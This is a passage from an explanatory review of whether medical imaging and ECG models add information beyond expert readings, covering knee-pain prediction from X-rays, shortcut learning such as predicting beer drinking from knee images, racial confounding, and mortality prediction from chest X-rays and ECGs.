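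If the expert's read covaries with the outcome within a group of cases that no model in the class can tell apart, a simple regression on that read provably has a lower mean squared error in the group than any of those models. The error is lower by at least four times the square of the covariance, less a small tolerance. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, no model can predict which half, and a radiologist is right on 70% of both the sick and the healthy. The covariance between the radiologist's read and the disease is 0.1, so the regression lowers the mean squared error by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

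The main experiment tested eight leading models on detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the accuracy of three radiologists was statistically indistinguishable from that of the models. But in the 148 X-rays (29.6%) where all eight models reported a collapse, the radiologists could separate some of the healthy patients from the sick. They correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy patients and caught 84%, 73% and 93% of the sick ones, respectively. With random guessing, the two rates would add up to about 100%, but the radiologists' rates add up to 127%, 121% and 112%.

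However, five other radiologists had set the "sick" and "healthy" labels by majority vote, so some of the three radiologists' advantage may come from sharing those five's habits of reading images rather than from better judging the state of the lung.

A second experiment in the same paper has a real outcome: whether a group succeeded in an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out. People guessed the outcome from photographs of groups who had just made the attempt. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, and an algorithm using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. Yet among photographs to which the algorithm gave similar scores, people's guesses still predicted which groups had escaped. The participants could see the whole photograph, including facial expressions, so a network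 trained on the images might have captured the extra information in their guesses.

### A noisy grade makes almost any score look informative

A model can pass the test of added information even if it measures the same thing as the expert. Suppose each patient has a true disease severity, S, with a variance of 1. The expert's grade, E, and the model's score, M, each equal S plus noise with a variance of 1. Pain, Y, equals S plus noise with a variance of 3, because much of pain has nothing to do with the joint. The three noise terms are independent.

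The variance of Y is 1 + 3 = 4 and the variance of E is 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance of Y and E is 1, since severity is all they share. R² for the expert alone is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

1² / (4 × 2) = 0.125.

With both E and M, the best prediction of pain is (E + M)/3. It accounts for 2/3 of a unit of the variance in pain, so R² is (2/3)/4, or 0.167. R² has risen by a third, even though the model detects nothing about the disease that the expert doesn't. The gain comes from having two noisy measurements of severity instead of one, much as two blood-pressure readings give a better estimate than one.

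A larger sample doesn't help. With 1,000 patients, the likelihood-ratio statistic would be about 1,000 × ln(0.875/0.833), or 49, far above the cut-off of 3.84. The swap test would fail in the same way, because two patients with the same grade can still differ in true severity.

Researchers who study the effects of treatments have a similar problem when they adjust for variables they can't measure exactly, such as motivation. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett, 2026) shows that the usual adjustments for such variables give biased estimates with misleading margins of error. Perrett proposes estimating the measurement error and the treatment effect in a single statistical model.

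### Choosing a fair human comparator

In this example, a second radiologist would add exactly as much as the model. A fairer test therefore compares the model with the average of several independent reads, which is less noisy than a single read.

| Radiologists averaged | R² of the panel alone | R² with the model added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.188 | 0.021 |
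| 5 | 0.208 | 0.214 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.002 |

If a model still adds substantially to a large panel's grades, noise in individual grades can't explain the improvement. The model must be using something that radiologists as a group don't put into their grades, which could be a sign of disease they all overlook or just the patient's age. Including age, sex and weight in both regressions rules those out as explanations.

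Most studies can't afford ten reads per image, but a second read of some images is enough for a rough check. In the example, two radiologists' grades have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing the single expert's R² by that correlation gives 0.125/0.5 = 0.25, the R² that a perfect measurement of severity would achieve. The combined R² of 0.167 for the model and expert is well within that limit. Noise in the grade couldn't account for a combined R² of 0.35, provided the two radiologists' errors were independent. If the radiologists tend to make the same mistakes, the correlation is too high and the limit is too low.

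A model can beat a second radiologist without detecting anything new. For example, if the variance of the model's noise were 0.5 instead of 1, the model and expert together would reach an R² of 0.188, above the 0.167 of two radiologists. A network trained only on experts' grades might have noise this low, because random errors in its training labels average out. It could then add information to any one expert's grade despite having learned only how experts grade.

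Experts and models may also work from different information. An emergency doctor can talk to the patient, while a radiologist in a study may see only the image. A model that adds information to a grade based on the image alone may not add any to the judgment of a doctor who has also examined the patient. Likewise, a doctor may add information to a model's prediction only because nobody gave the model the patient's notes.

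The expert's scale may also never have been meant to predict the outcome. Knee grades measure joint damage rather than pain, and ejection fraction, the comparator in a study of sudden cardiac death, measures how well the heart pumps. A radiologist may notice a feature associated with pain but have nowhere to record it on a five-step scale. In that case, a model that adds predictive information to the grade has improved on the scale, but not necessarily on the radiologist. To test the radiologist, researchers would have to ask for a prediction of pain, after some practice with the right answers. Some participants in the escape-room study had up to twelve labelled examples, whereas a model may train on thousands.

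## Knee pain predicted from X-rays

Osteoarthritis of the knee, a gradual breakdown of the joint, affects about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists assign a Kellgren–Lawrence grade (KLG) by looking for bony spurs, hardened bone and a narrower gap between the bones. *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs* describes the five grades as no changes (0), doubtful (1), early (2), moderate (3) and end-stage disease (4). The grade helps determine who is eligible for treatment and who can join a clinical trial, according to *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America.

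The grade predicts pain poorly. Some people with normal X-rays are in severe pain, and some with end-stage disease have almost none. Black patients in the United States also report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Researchers have usually attributed this to causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation. Or Black patients' knees may have more damage that the grade misses, because Kellgren and Lawrence developed it in the 1950s in white British populations. Surgery and physical therapy can help if the cause is in the knee, but not if it is stress.

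In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported, then checked whether its predictions accounted for more of the racial gap than KLG did.

### Training on pain scores

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues analyzed 4,172 participants from five recruitment sites, who each had up to five visits over four years. Each knee at each visit counted as one observation, for a total of 36,369.

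The outcome label was the pain score from the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), a questionnaire about how often the knee hurts and how much it hurts during activities such as straightening it. The score runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more pain. The standard cut-off for severe pain is 86.1 or below, which is broad enough that 38% of the knees in the test data met it.

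The network received an X-ray of both knees and predicted the pain score for one of them. It also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including KLG and the size of bony spurs. Training minimised

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ · Σ (C_j − Ĉ_j)²,

where Y is the reported pain score, C_j is the radiologists' reading of feature j, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The weight λ sets how much the radiologists' features count. These extra targets were meant to steer the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Expert reads therefore helped to train the model, but the researchers chose its settings by how well it predicted pain.

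They held out 1,295 patients, about a third of the total, and ran no analyses on them until they had fixed the training procedure.

### How much better than the grade?

On the held-out patients, the model's predictions had an R² of 0.16 for pain, compared with 0.10 for KLG. Both values are low. Predicting the average pain score for everyone would give a typical error of 16.2 points, the standard deviation of the score. Using KLG reduces that error to about 15.4 points, and using the model reduces it to about 14.8.

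When Pierson and colleagues included both the model's score and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade in one regression to predict pain, the score remained significant (P < 0.001) but the grade did not (P = 0.20). The score therefore added information about pain beyond the grade, with no detectable contribution from the grade once the score was included.

Noise in a single radiologist's grade is unlikely to explain this result, although noise alone can let a model pass that test. To check their method, the researchers trained the same type of network to predict KLG, and it accounted for 87% of the variation in the grade. A network can't predict random reading errors on new X-rays, so those errors make up at most 13% of the variation. Dividing KLG's R² by 0.87 gives roughly 0.115 for a noise-free grade, still well below 0.16.

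KLG having only five levels doesn't explain the model's advantage either. When the researchers sorted the model's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the KLG groups, the R² was still 0.15, and the two scales agreed on only 49% of knees. The model also did better than radiologists' readings of MRI scans, which were available for 22% of observations (0.20 compared with 0.14).

It is less clear whether the model found something that radiologists don't look for. The 19 recorded features together accounted for 73% of the variation in its score, and controlling for them didn't change the relationship between the score and pain. However, radiologists recorded most of these features only for people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. A small bone spur in an early case could therefore look like a discovery, even though a radiologist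 would have noted it if asked.

### The arithmetic of the pain gap

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' (97% of the others were white). To find out how much of this gap a severity measure accounts for, Pierson and colleagues fitted the regression

pain = a + b · Black + c · severity + error,

where "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for the others. The coefficient b is the gap that remains between patients with the same severity. With KLG as the measure, b was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for (10.6 − 9.7)/10.6, or about 9% of the gap. With the model's score, b was 6.1 points, a reduction of 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). They repeated the calculation for income and education:

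| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | After adjusting for KLG | After adjusting for the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the extra pain comes from factors within the knee that standard measures miss. One of them, Jure Leskovec, said more bluntly in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), "The pain is in the knee." The researchers were more careful in the paper, where they acknowledged that they couldn't determine which features of the knee the model was using.

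### Could the model be recognising race?

The adjusted gap shrinks by c times the difference between the two groups' average severity scores. A drop of 4.5 points therefore means the model predicted, on average, about 5 points more pain for Black patients' knees. This could be because those knees were more damaged, or because the model detected race and had learned that Black patients report more pain.

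If the score were nothing but a rough guess at race, it wouldn't shrink the gap, because the regression already includes each patient's actual race. The danger is a score that mixes race with real damage. Suppose knee damage is equally common in both groups, and Black patients report 10.6 points more pain entirely because of stress. A network measures the damage correctly and adds 5 points whenever it recognises a Black patient, since this makes its predictions more accurate. Counting more pain as a higher number,

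pain = damage + 10.6 · Black + error

score = damage + 5 · Black,

and so

pain = score + 5.6 · Black + error.

The adjusted gap is now 5.6 points. The score appears to account for 47% of the disparity, even though none of the disparity comes from the knee.

Pierson and colleagues tested whether their model was only predicting race or social status. When they regressed pain on the model's score, the coefficient was 0.94, and it fell to 0.83 after they controlled for race, income and education. The model also predicted pain better than KLG in every group they examined, including Black patients. The mixed score in the example would pass both tests too, so the tests show that the model uses more than race to predict pain, but they don't rule out that part of the 43% comes from race.

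In a more informative experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with five networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as KLG did, and those trained on diverse samples reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. KLG accounts for about 9% of the gap, so the network trained without Black patients accounted for about a fifth of it, and the others for more than two-fifths on average.

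A network trained without X-rays from Black patients can't have learned that Black patients report more pain. The first fifth is therefore the best evidence that part of the gap is visible in the knee, although the network could have used traits such as body weight that differ between groups and predict pain in everyone. Pierson and colleagues attribute the rest to diverse training data, because the network may have learned from it to detect signs of damage that are more common in Black patients. But the network could also have learned to recognise race from the same data.

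Later work made that possibility harder to dismiss. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they can't tell from a scan. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, mostly of the chest but also of hands and necks, and 0.81 for mammograms. Body mass index alone gave 0.55. The networks could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays, and a ninth of the image was usually enough. Gichoya and colleagues didn't test knees, but ZME Science reports that a later study, discussed below, predicted race from the same collection of knee X-rays that Pierson and colleagues used.

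The result doesn't hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasounds, but predicted race much less accurately, and that the race predictions did not transfer well between hospitals. This suggests that the networks were predicting other traits that differ between racial groups. If the knee network did the same, its score could still shrink the gap for reasons unrelated to joint damage.

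### Who would qualify for a new knee

Pierson and colleagues also simulated replacing KLG with the model's score in decisions about knee replacement. Under one rule, a knee qualified if it had severe pain and a KLG of 3 or 4. The other rule used the model's score in place of KLG, divided into five groups of matching size. With the model's score, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that had severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%. For lower-income patients, the share that qualified rose from 10% to 13%.

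They call this analysis speculative because their data don't show how surgeons decide. Formal guidelines require only some damage on the X-ray, though in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. In the same data, Black patients were less likely than others to have had knee surgery and had about twice the odds of taking opioids.

No trial has shown that patients the model selects benefit from knee replacement. If the score partly reflects race, some of the additional knees would qualify for surgery without having any more damage for a surgeon to remove. The simulation's result therefore depends more than the R² does on whether the score reflects race.

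### Clinics, body weight and image artifacts

The model could also use shortcuts other than race. An X-ray can contain clues about the clinic, the machine or the patient's weight, and any of these could be associated with pain.

Pierson and colleagues controlled for recruitment site, visit, age, sex, marital status, body mass index, past knee surgery or injury, smoking and drinking. The coefficient on the model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so these factors may explain some, but not most, of the score's relationship with pain. The model also had a higher R² than KLG within each of four ranges of body mass index, so weight is unlikely to explain all of the model's advantage.

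To test whether the network relied on clues specific to one clinic, the researchers trained it on four sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The network's average R² was 0.13, compared with 0.10 for KLG, and it reduced the racial gap by 31%, compared with 7% for KLG. This rules out a model that works only by recognising familiar clinics, but not one that uses a shortcut common to all five, such as a difference between machines that several of them used.

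The weakest of the checks is a heatmap. The researchers covered small regions of an X-ray one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In their published example, regions in and around the joint had the most influence. But the joint also varies with age, sex and weight, so the heatmap doesn't show that the network was responding to disease.

Comparing the two knees of the same person would be a better test. The person's race, weight and clinic are the same for both knees, and the X-ray image usually is too, so none of these could explain why the model predicted more pain in the knee that hurt more.

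### The Dartmouth studies: pain, beer and refried beans

In 2023, Hill, Byrum and colleagues at Dartmouth repeated the pain prediction on the same dataset in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*. They cropped each image to a single knee, partly to remove marks that could identify the clinic, and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. The R² for pain was 0.140 on 959 held-out patients, so pain was about as predictable from a small picture of one knee as in the earlier study. This isn't an independent replication, since both studies used the same participants. They also didn't examine racial gaps.

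Their model detected some cases where the grade did not match the pain. About 19% of the grade-0 knees in the test data were in severe pain by the KOOS cut-off, and the model identified more than half of them. Of the grade-4 knees, 27% were not in severe pain, and the model identified 15% of those. The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many painless grade-0 knees the model wrongly flagged.

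The predictions are of little use for individual patients. The model was 95.5% accurate at telling whether a knee's score was below 50, but it identified only 4 of the 472 knees that scored below 50. Calling every knee "50 or above" would have been 95.6% accurate. Part of the difficulty is measurement error in the label. Hill and colleagues note that a person's KOOS has to change by at least 20 points to be distinguishable from this error.

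They also argued that the best possible prediction from an image sets a lower bound on how much of the pain comes from the knee's structure. That holds only if the network predicts pain from structure, and the group's next study showed why this isn't safe to assume.

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. ZME Science reports these figures as accuracy. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on how common beer drinking is. If 73% of participants drank beer, a model that labeled everyone a beer drinker would be 73% accurate.

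The researchers, quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, write that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". They also reject chance as an explanation. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the models used differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. ZME Science adds that the models could predict the patient's sex and race and the manufacturer of the X-ray machine.

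Suppose the patients came from two clinics of equal size, and 70% of patients at one and 40% at the other drink beer. A model that recognised only the clinic would predict beer drinking with an AUC of about 0.65, without detecting any effect of beer on the knee. Combining the clinic with sex or age could raise the AUC further.

Removing such clues helped only slightly. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the researchers stopped the network from learning one clue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The models also produced heatmaps for refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a commentary on the language used to describe AI, calls these heatmaps spurious.

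### What the beer result implies about pain

The beer result shows that being able to predict a trait from these X-rays isn't evidence that the trait affects the knee. The AUC for beer was 0.73, not far below the 0.78 that Hill and colleagues had reported for extreme pain (a KOOS below 40). A plausible heatmap doesn't show whether a model is detecting a trait's effect on the knee or inferring the trait from signs of something else, such as sex or age. Cropping the image doesn't settle this either, because sex and age can affect the bones themselves.

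But the pain model may not work the same way. Joint damage is a known cause of pain, and KLG, which radiologists assign from visible damage, predicts pain on its own. KLG also accounts for 57% of the variation in the Pierson model's score, so much of that score tracks visible disease. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect eating beans to affect a knee X-ray. Pierson and colleagues also controlled for several traits that could link an X-ray to beer, including site, sex, age and drinking.

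The Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rayed participants at scheduled research visits, whether or not their knees hurt, so its images carry less information about doctors' decisions than routine hospital X-rays would.

The model's advantage over KLG in predicting pain is therefore probably real, at least among these participants, though some of it may come from shortcuts that the controls didn't cover. The evidence that 43% of the racial gap originates in the knee is much weaker. A modest amount of race recognition would change that figure a lot but barely affect R², because Black patients made up only 16% of the test group.

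### Tests in other patients

Pierson and colleagues wrote that other researchers needed to validate their findings in independent populations, but research on knee X-rays still depends heavily on the same volunteers. In *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, Gillani, von Eisenhart-Rothe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that forecast how the disease develops, which is a different task from estimating current pain. All but one trained models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only 27% tested them on outside data. The median AUC was 0.81 in internal tests and 0.75 in external ones. Only two studies predicted worsening symptoms alone, and neither used patients from outside the Initiative.

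A second American cohort, the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study, could provide an outside test. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* used that cohort's 3,026 patients to train a model that predicts knee replacement, then tested it on the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Researchers could do the same for pain, but only about 17% of the second cohort's patients are not white, which would limit comparisons between racial groups.

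*Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction* (Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025), from Emory University in Atlanta, appears to be the closest outside test so far. It used X-rays of 17,157 patients who had rated their pain from 0 to 10 within a week of the scan. Four models had typical errors of 2.47 to 2.60 points, with similar patterns of error across racial groups. Chavoshi and colleagues trained new models instead of testing the original one, and they did not report how well KLG alone predicts pain in these patients or how much of the racial gap their models account for.

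The full Emory collection could answer both questions. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, who had knee X-rays at four hospitals between 2002 and 2021. Average knee pain was 4.7 out of 10 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients. These are routine X-rays, so they may reflect doctors' decisions more than the Initiative's do. The collection's KLG values also come from an AI model. It matched the recorded grade on 75.9% of knees in another dataset, but Price and colleagues did not systematically check it on their own images. Errors in those grades would make any pain model look better by comparison, so a fair test would need radiologists to grade at least a sample of the knees.

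## Death predicted from chest X-rays and ECGs

Death is easier to record than pain, so several research groups have linked routine medical recordings to death records and trained networks to predict which patients would die. Chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs) suit this work because hospitals make so many of them. An ECG traces the heart's electrical activity, usually for about ten seconds.

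Older people are more likely to die, and chest X-rays and ECGs both change with age, so a network that only estimated a patient's age would predict death fairly well. The important measure is how much the X-ray or ECG improves on a prediction made from age, sex and already diagnosed illnesses.

### Chest X-rays from two screening trials

Lu, Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs*, trained a network called CXR-risk to predict death within 12 years from chest X-rays alone, without age or sex as inputs. They used 85,748 X-rays of 41,856 participants in an American cancer-screening trial. The participants were 55 to 74 years old, had no symptoms, and were X-rayed on a yearly schedule, so having an X-ray didn't mean that a doctor was worried. The researchers tested the network on 10,464 other participants and on 5,493 heavy smokers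 from a second screening trial, which had a shorter follow-up.

| Risk group | Died in the first trial (about 12 years) | Died in the second trial (about 6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Low | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| Moderate | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| High | 24.9% | 9.8% |
| Very high | 53.0% | 33.9% |

Much of this difference comes from age and existing illness. Lu and colleagues measured it with hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups die. In the first trial, people in the very-high-risk group died at 18.3 times the rate of people in the very-low-risk group. The researchers then adjusted for ten risk factors, including age, sex, smoking, diabetes and a past heart attack, stroke or cancer, and for nine kinds of abnormality that radiologists had looked for on the same X-rays. The ratio fell to 4.8 in the first trial and from 15.2 to 7.0 in the second. For comparison,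 diabetes had an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.7 in the first trial and 1.5 in the second.

These ratios compare the lowest-risk group with the very-high-risk group, which included fewer than 5% of the people in either test. Across all participants in the first trial, the risk factors and radiologists' findings together had an AUC of 0.76, and adding the network's score raised it to 0.78. In the second trial, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73. The score alone had an AUC of 0.75 in the first trial, so a single X-ray predicted death about as well as a questionnaire on age, habits and medical history (0.76).

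Some of the remaining gain could come from risk factors that the questionnaire measured too coarsely. It recorded smoking only as current, former or never, so a network that detected how heavily someone had smoked would appear to add new information. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the second trial admitted only heavy smokers and the adjusted hazard ratio was no lower there.

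### ECGs that physicians had read as normal

In *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data*, Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict death within a year, using 1.17 million ECGs from 253,397 patients at a regional US health system. On 168,914 held-out patients, of whom 14,207 died within the year, the network's AUC was 0.88.

The network also predicted death among patients whose ECGs a physician had read as normal. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a systematic review, reports an AUC of 0.85 for this group and a hazard ratio of 9.5 for the patients the network predicted would die compared with the others.

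Age probably accounts for part of that. A 30-year-old and an 85-year-old can both have a normal ECG, but the 85-year-old is far more likely to die within a year. *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019), a preprint of the study, compared the network with a simpler model that used standard ECG measurements, age and sex. The network predicted better, so the trace seems to contain information that those measurements miss. But the simpler model had no access to diagnoses, so this comparison doesn't show how much the network would add for a doctor who already knows that the patient has cancer.

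### AIRE and the patient's known illnesses

Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024) came closer to answering that in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*. They trained and tested their model, AIRE, on 1.16 million ECGs from 189,539 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. AIRE estimates the chance that a patient will still be alive at a series of times up to ten years ahead, rather than a single risk of death within a year. Training can therefore include patients who drop out of the records, because someone last seen alive after two years still provides two years of evidence about survival.

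These studies usually report the C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for time. It is the share of usable pairs of patients in which the one who died first had the higher predicted risk, and random guessing gives 0.5. AIRE's C-index was 0.775 on held-out patients. It rose to 0.794 when Sau and colleagues combined AIRE's output with age, sex and standard ECG measurements. A regression that used all the other factors, including cardiovascular risk factors, but not AIRE's output reached 0.759.

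The gain of 0.035 may overstate what AIRE adds to a patient's full medical record. The cardiovascular risk factors were diabetes, high blood pressure, smoking, high cholesterol and ethnicity. They did not include cancer or kidney failure, which kill many hospital patients and could affect an ECG.

Results within a single disease are more informative, because every patient has the same main diagnosis. Among patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, the C-index was 0.683 with the other factors, which included ultrasound measurements of the heart, and AIRE raised it to 0.709. In primary pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, AIRE raised it from 0.700 to 0.753. *Using AI-ECG to Stratify Long-Term Mortality Risk and Prognosis in TAVR Patients* followed 251 people who had an aortic valve replaced through a catheter. An ECG model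 rated 39 of them as high-risk, and 24 of those died within three years, compared with 35 of the other 212. The hazard ratio was 3.49 after adjustment for age, two other heart and artery conditions and details of the procedure. With only 59 deaths, this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.96 to 6.22).

AIRE predicted death less well in healthier people. A version that the researchers had adapted for primary care had a C-index of 0.638 among 42,386 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. Only 526 of the volunteers died during follow-up.

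### How far age and sex go by themselves

An ECG model should at least beat a model that uses only age and sex, which a doctor can learn without an ECG. In *A Closer Look at Mortality Risk Prediction from Electrocardiograms*, Lukyanenko, Mayourian and colleagues (2024) found 14 earlier studies that had trained models on more than 25,000 ECGs, fewer than half of which had explicitly compared their model with a simpler one. The researchers then trained 554 models, mostly on two public collections, Code-15 (from primary care in Brazil) and MIMIC-IV (from the Boston hospital that AIRE's developers also used). They also trained models on patients of Boston Children's Hospital, many of whom had been born with heart defects.

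| C-index for death | Age and sex only | ECG only | ECG, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian primary care | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Boston Children's Hospital | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Adding the ECG to age and sex improved prediction by 0.03 in Brazil and by 0.12 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. A likely reason is that age better distinguishes the Brazilian patients who died from those who didn't. Their average ages were 70 and 50, compared with 73 and 61 in Boston. Lukyanenko and colleagues suggest that ECG models may be more useful in acute care than in outpatient care.

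A gain of 0.03 can still matter when few people die. Among patients whom a model flags as likely to die within a year, the share who do depends on the cut-off. Averaged over the possible cut-offs, adding the ECG to age and sex raised that share from about 4% to 7% in Brazil and from 25% to 45% at Beth Israel Deaconess.

The models did worse at other hospitals. One trained on ECGs, age and sex at Beth Israel Deaconess had a C-index of 0.70 in Brazil. A model trained at the same hospital on age and sex alone scored 0.79 there, so adding the ECG made the predictions worse. AIRE's C-index in Brazilian primary care was also below 0.79, at 0.762. After Sau and colleagues retrained it on Brazilian ECGs, it scored 0.802, and in one subset of these patients it reached 0.823 when combined with age and sex. AIRE's advantage over simple predictors in Boston therefore didn't carry over to Brazil without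 retraining, and it was small even afterwards.

These results also make AUCs from different hospitals hard to compare. The systematic review lists an AUC for predicting one-year mortality of 0.812 in one study and 0.894 in another, at a Taiwanese hospital. A reader can't tell which model gets more predictive information from the ECG without knowing how well age alone predicts death at each hospital.

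### Death as a label

Death from any cause is one of the most reliable outcome labels in medicine because nobody has to judge the cause. But researchers still have to find out who has died. Lu and colleagues could combine annual questionnaires with reports from relatives and the National Death Index, a register of deaths in the United States.

Other studies have less complete records. *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients* relied on one institution's electronic records. Its researchers thought they had missed few deaths elsewhere, because only 0.16% of readmissions were to other hospitals. But the readmission rate doesn't measure how many patients died at home.

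Two recent projects use MIMIC-IV to test foundation models, networks that learn general features of ECGs before developers adapt them to particular tasks. The projects use different records of death, so they may count different deaths among the same patients. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) combines deaths in hospital with those in the Massachusetts state registry, up to a year after a patient's last discharge. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), which trains models on Brazilian patients and tests them in Boston, uses the hospital's admission file.

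Leaving out everyone whose status is unknown can badly distort the death rate. Lukyanenko and colleagues imagine a study of 1,000 people in which 1% die and 90% drop out each year. After two years, 11 people have died and 8 are still in the study. Counting only those 19 people gives a death rate of 58%, although the real two-year risk is about 2%.

The larger weakness of all-cause death as an outcome is that it doesn't distinguish between deaths from heart attacks, cancer and car crashes. During training, a network can reduce its error by using any feature that is more common in people who die, whatever they die of. CXR-risk appears to have done this. After adjustment, its very-high-risk group in the first trial died of lung cancer at 11.1 times the rate of the very-low-risk group, of cardiovascular disease at 3.6 times the rate and of respiratory disease at 27.5 times the rate. Lu and colleagues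 conclude that the network isn't a lung-cancer detector and speculate that it provides a summary measure of health.

AIRE's predictions are similarly broad. In the UK Biobank, people with lower predicted survival tended to have weaker hearts and higher blood pressure, to smoke and drink more, and to have more signs of ageing on brain scans. A version of AIRE retrained to predict only non-cardiovascular deaths still had a C-index of 0.749. An ECG wouldn't normally reveal a tumour, so this version probably relies partly on age and general frailty. (Other researchers have trained networks to estimate age from ECGs directly, and those estimates also predict death.)

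A network can find some of this general signal without training on death records. dlaskalab's *ecg reconstruction risk* is a model trained only to fill in hidden parts of ECGs. Its errors are associated with all-cause mortality, which suggests that people with unusual ECGs are at higher risk. The developers still needed death records to find this association.

A general risk score gives a doctor little guidance on treatment. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs "does not specify a disease to be treated". A patient in the group with a 53% death rate might need a lung scan, a statin or help to stop smoking, and the score doesn't indicate which. Lu and colleagues suggest first checking that such patients have had the screening and preventive care that guidelines recommend. A warning could still be useful if it prompts a doctor to look for the cause. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert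 intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial that tested this.

Researchers can instead train on a narrower outcome. A 2026 study used sudden cardiac death, and *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs* used deaths from lung disease. A narrower label is easier to act on but brings back human judgment, because someone has to assign the cause of death. Sau and colleagues counted a death in Boston as cardiovascular if it came within 30 days of a diagnostic code for a condition such as a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Under that rule, a heart failure patient's death from pneumonia could count as cardiovascular.

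Dividing deaths by cause also leaves fewer deaths in each category, which makes estimates less precise. In the second screening trial, the adjusted hazard ratio for cardiovascular death in the very-high-risk group was 47.8, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.1 to 374.9.

### Did the models beat the experts?

In the first screening trial, the radiologists' nine findings alone had an AUC of 0.58 for death, compared with 0.75 for CXR-risk. As with the knee grades, this doesn't show that the model predicts better than a radiologist could, only that it predicts better than the recorded findings. The radiologists were looking for abnormalities that might need medical attention, such as nodules and enlarged hearts, not estimating how long patients would live. Lu and colleagues also point out that physicians may read thousands of chest X-rays in a career but rarely learn what happened to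 the patients ten years later, so they have little chance to learn which features predict survival.

The same applies to the normal ECGs. A physician who reads an ECG as normal means that it shows no recognised abnormality, so the reading is still correct if the patient dies of cancer eight months later.

Raghunath and colleagues showed three cardiologists 401 pairs of normal ECGs. In each pair, one ECG came from a patient who died within a year and the other from a patient who survived. The cardiologists often couldn't tell which patient had died, even after studying other pairs labelled with the answer.

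But every pair consisted of ECGs that the network had classified correctly. Suppose a cardiologist and a network each pick the right patient in 70% of all pairs, and their errors are independent. On the pairs the network got right, the cardiologist would still score 70%, while the network would score 100% by design. The exercise is good evidence that the network used features cardiologists don't readily see, but it can't show which is better at predicting death, because it left out every case the network got wrong.

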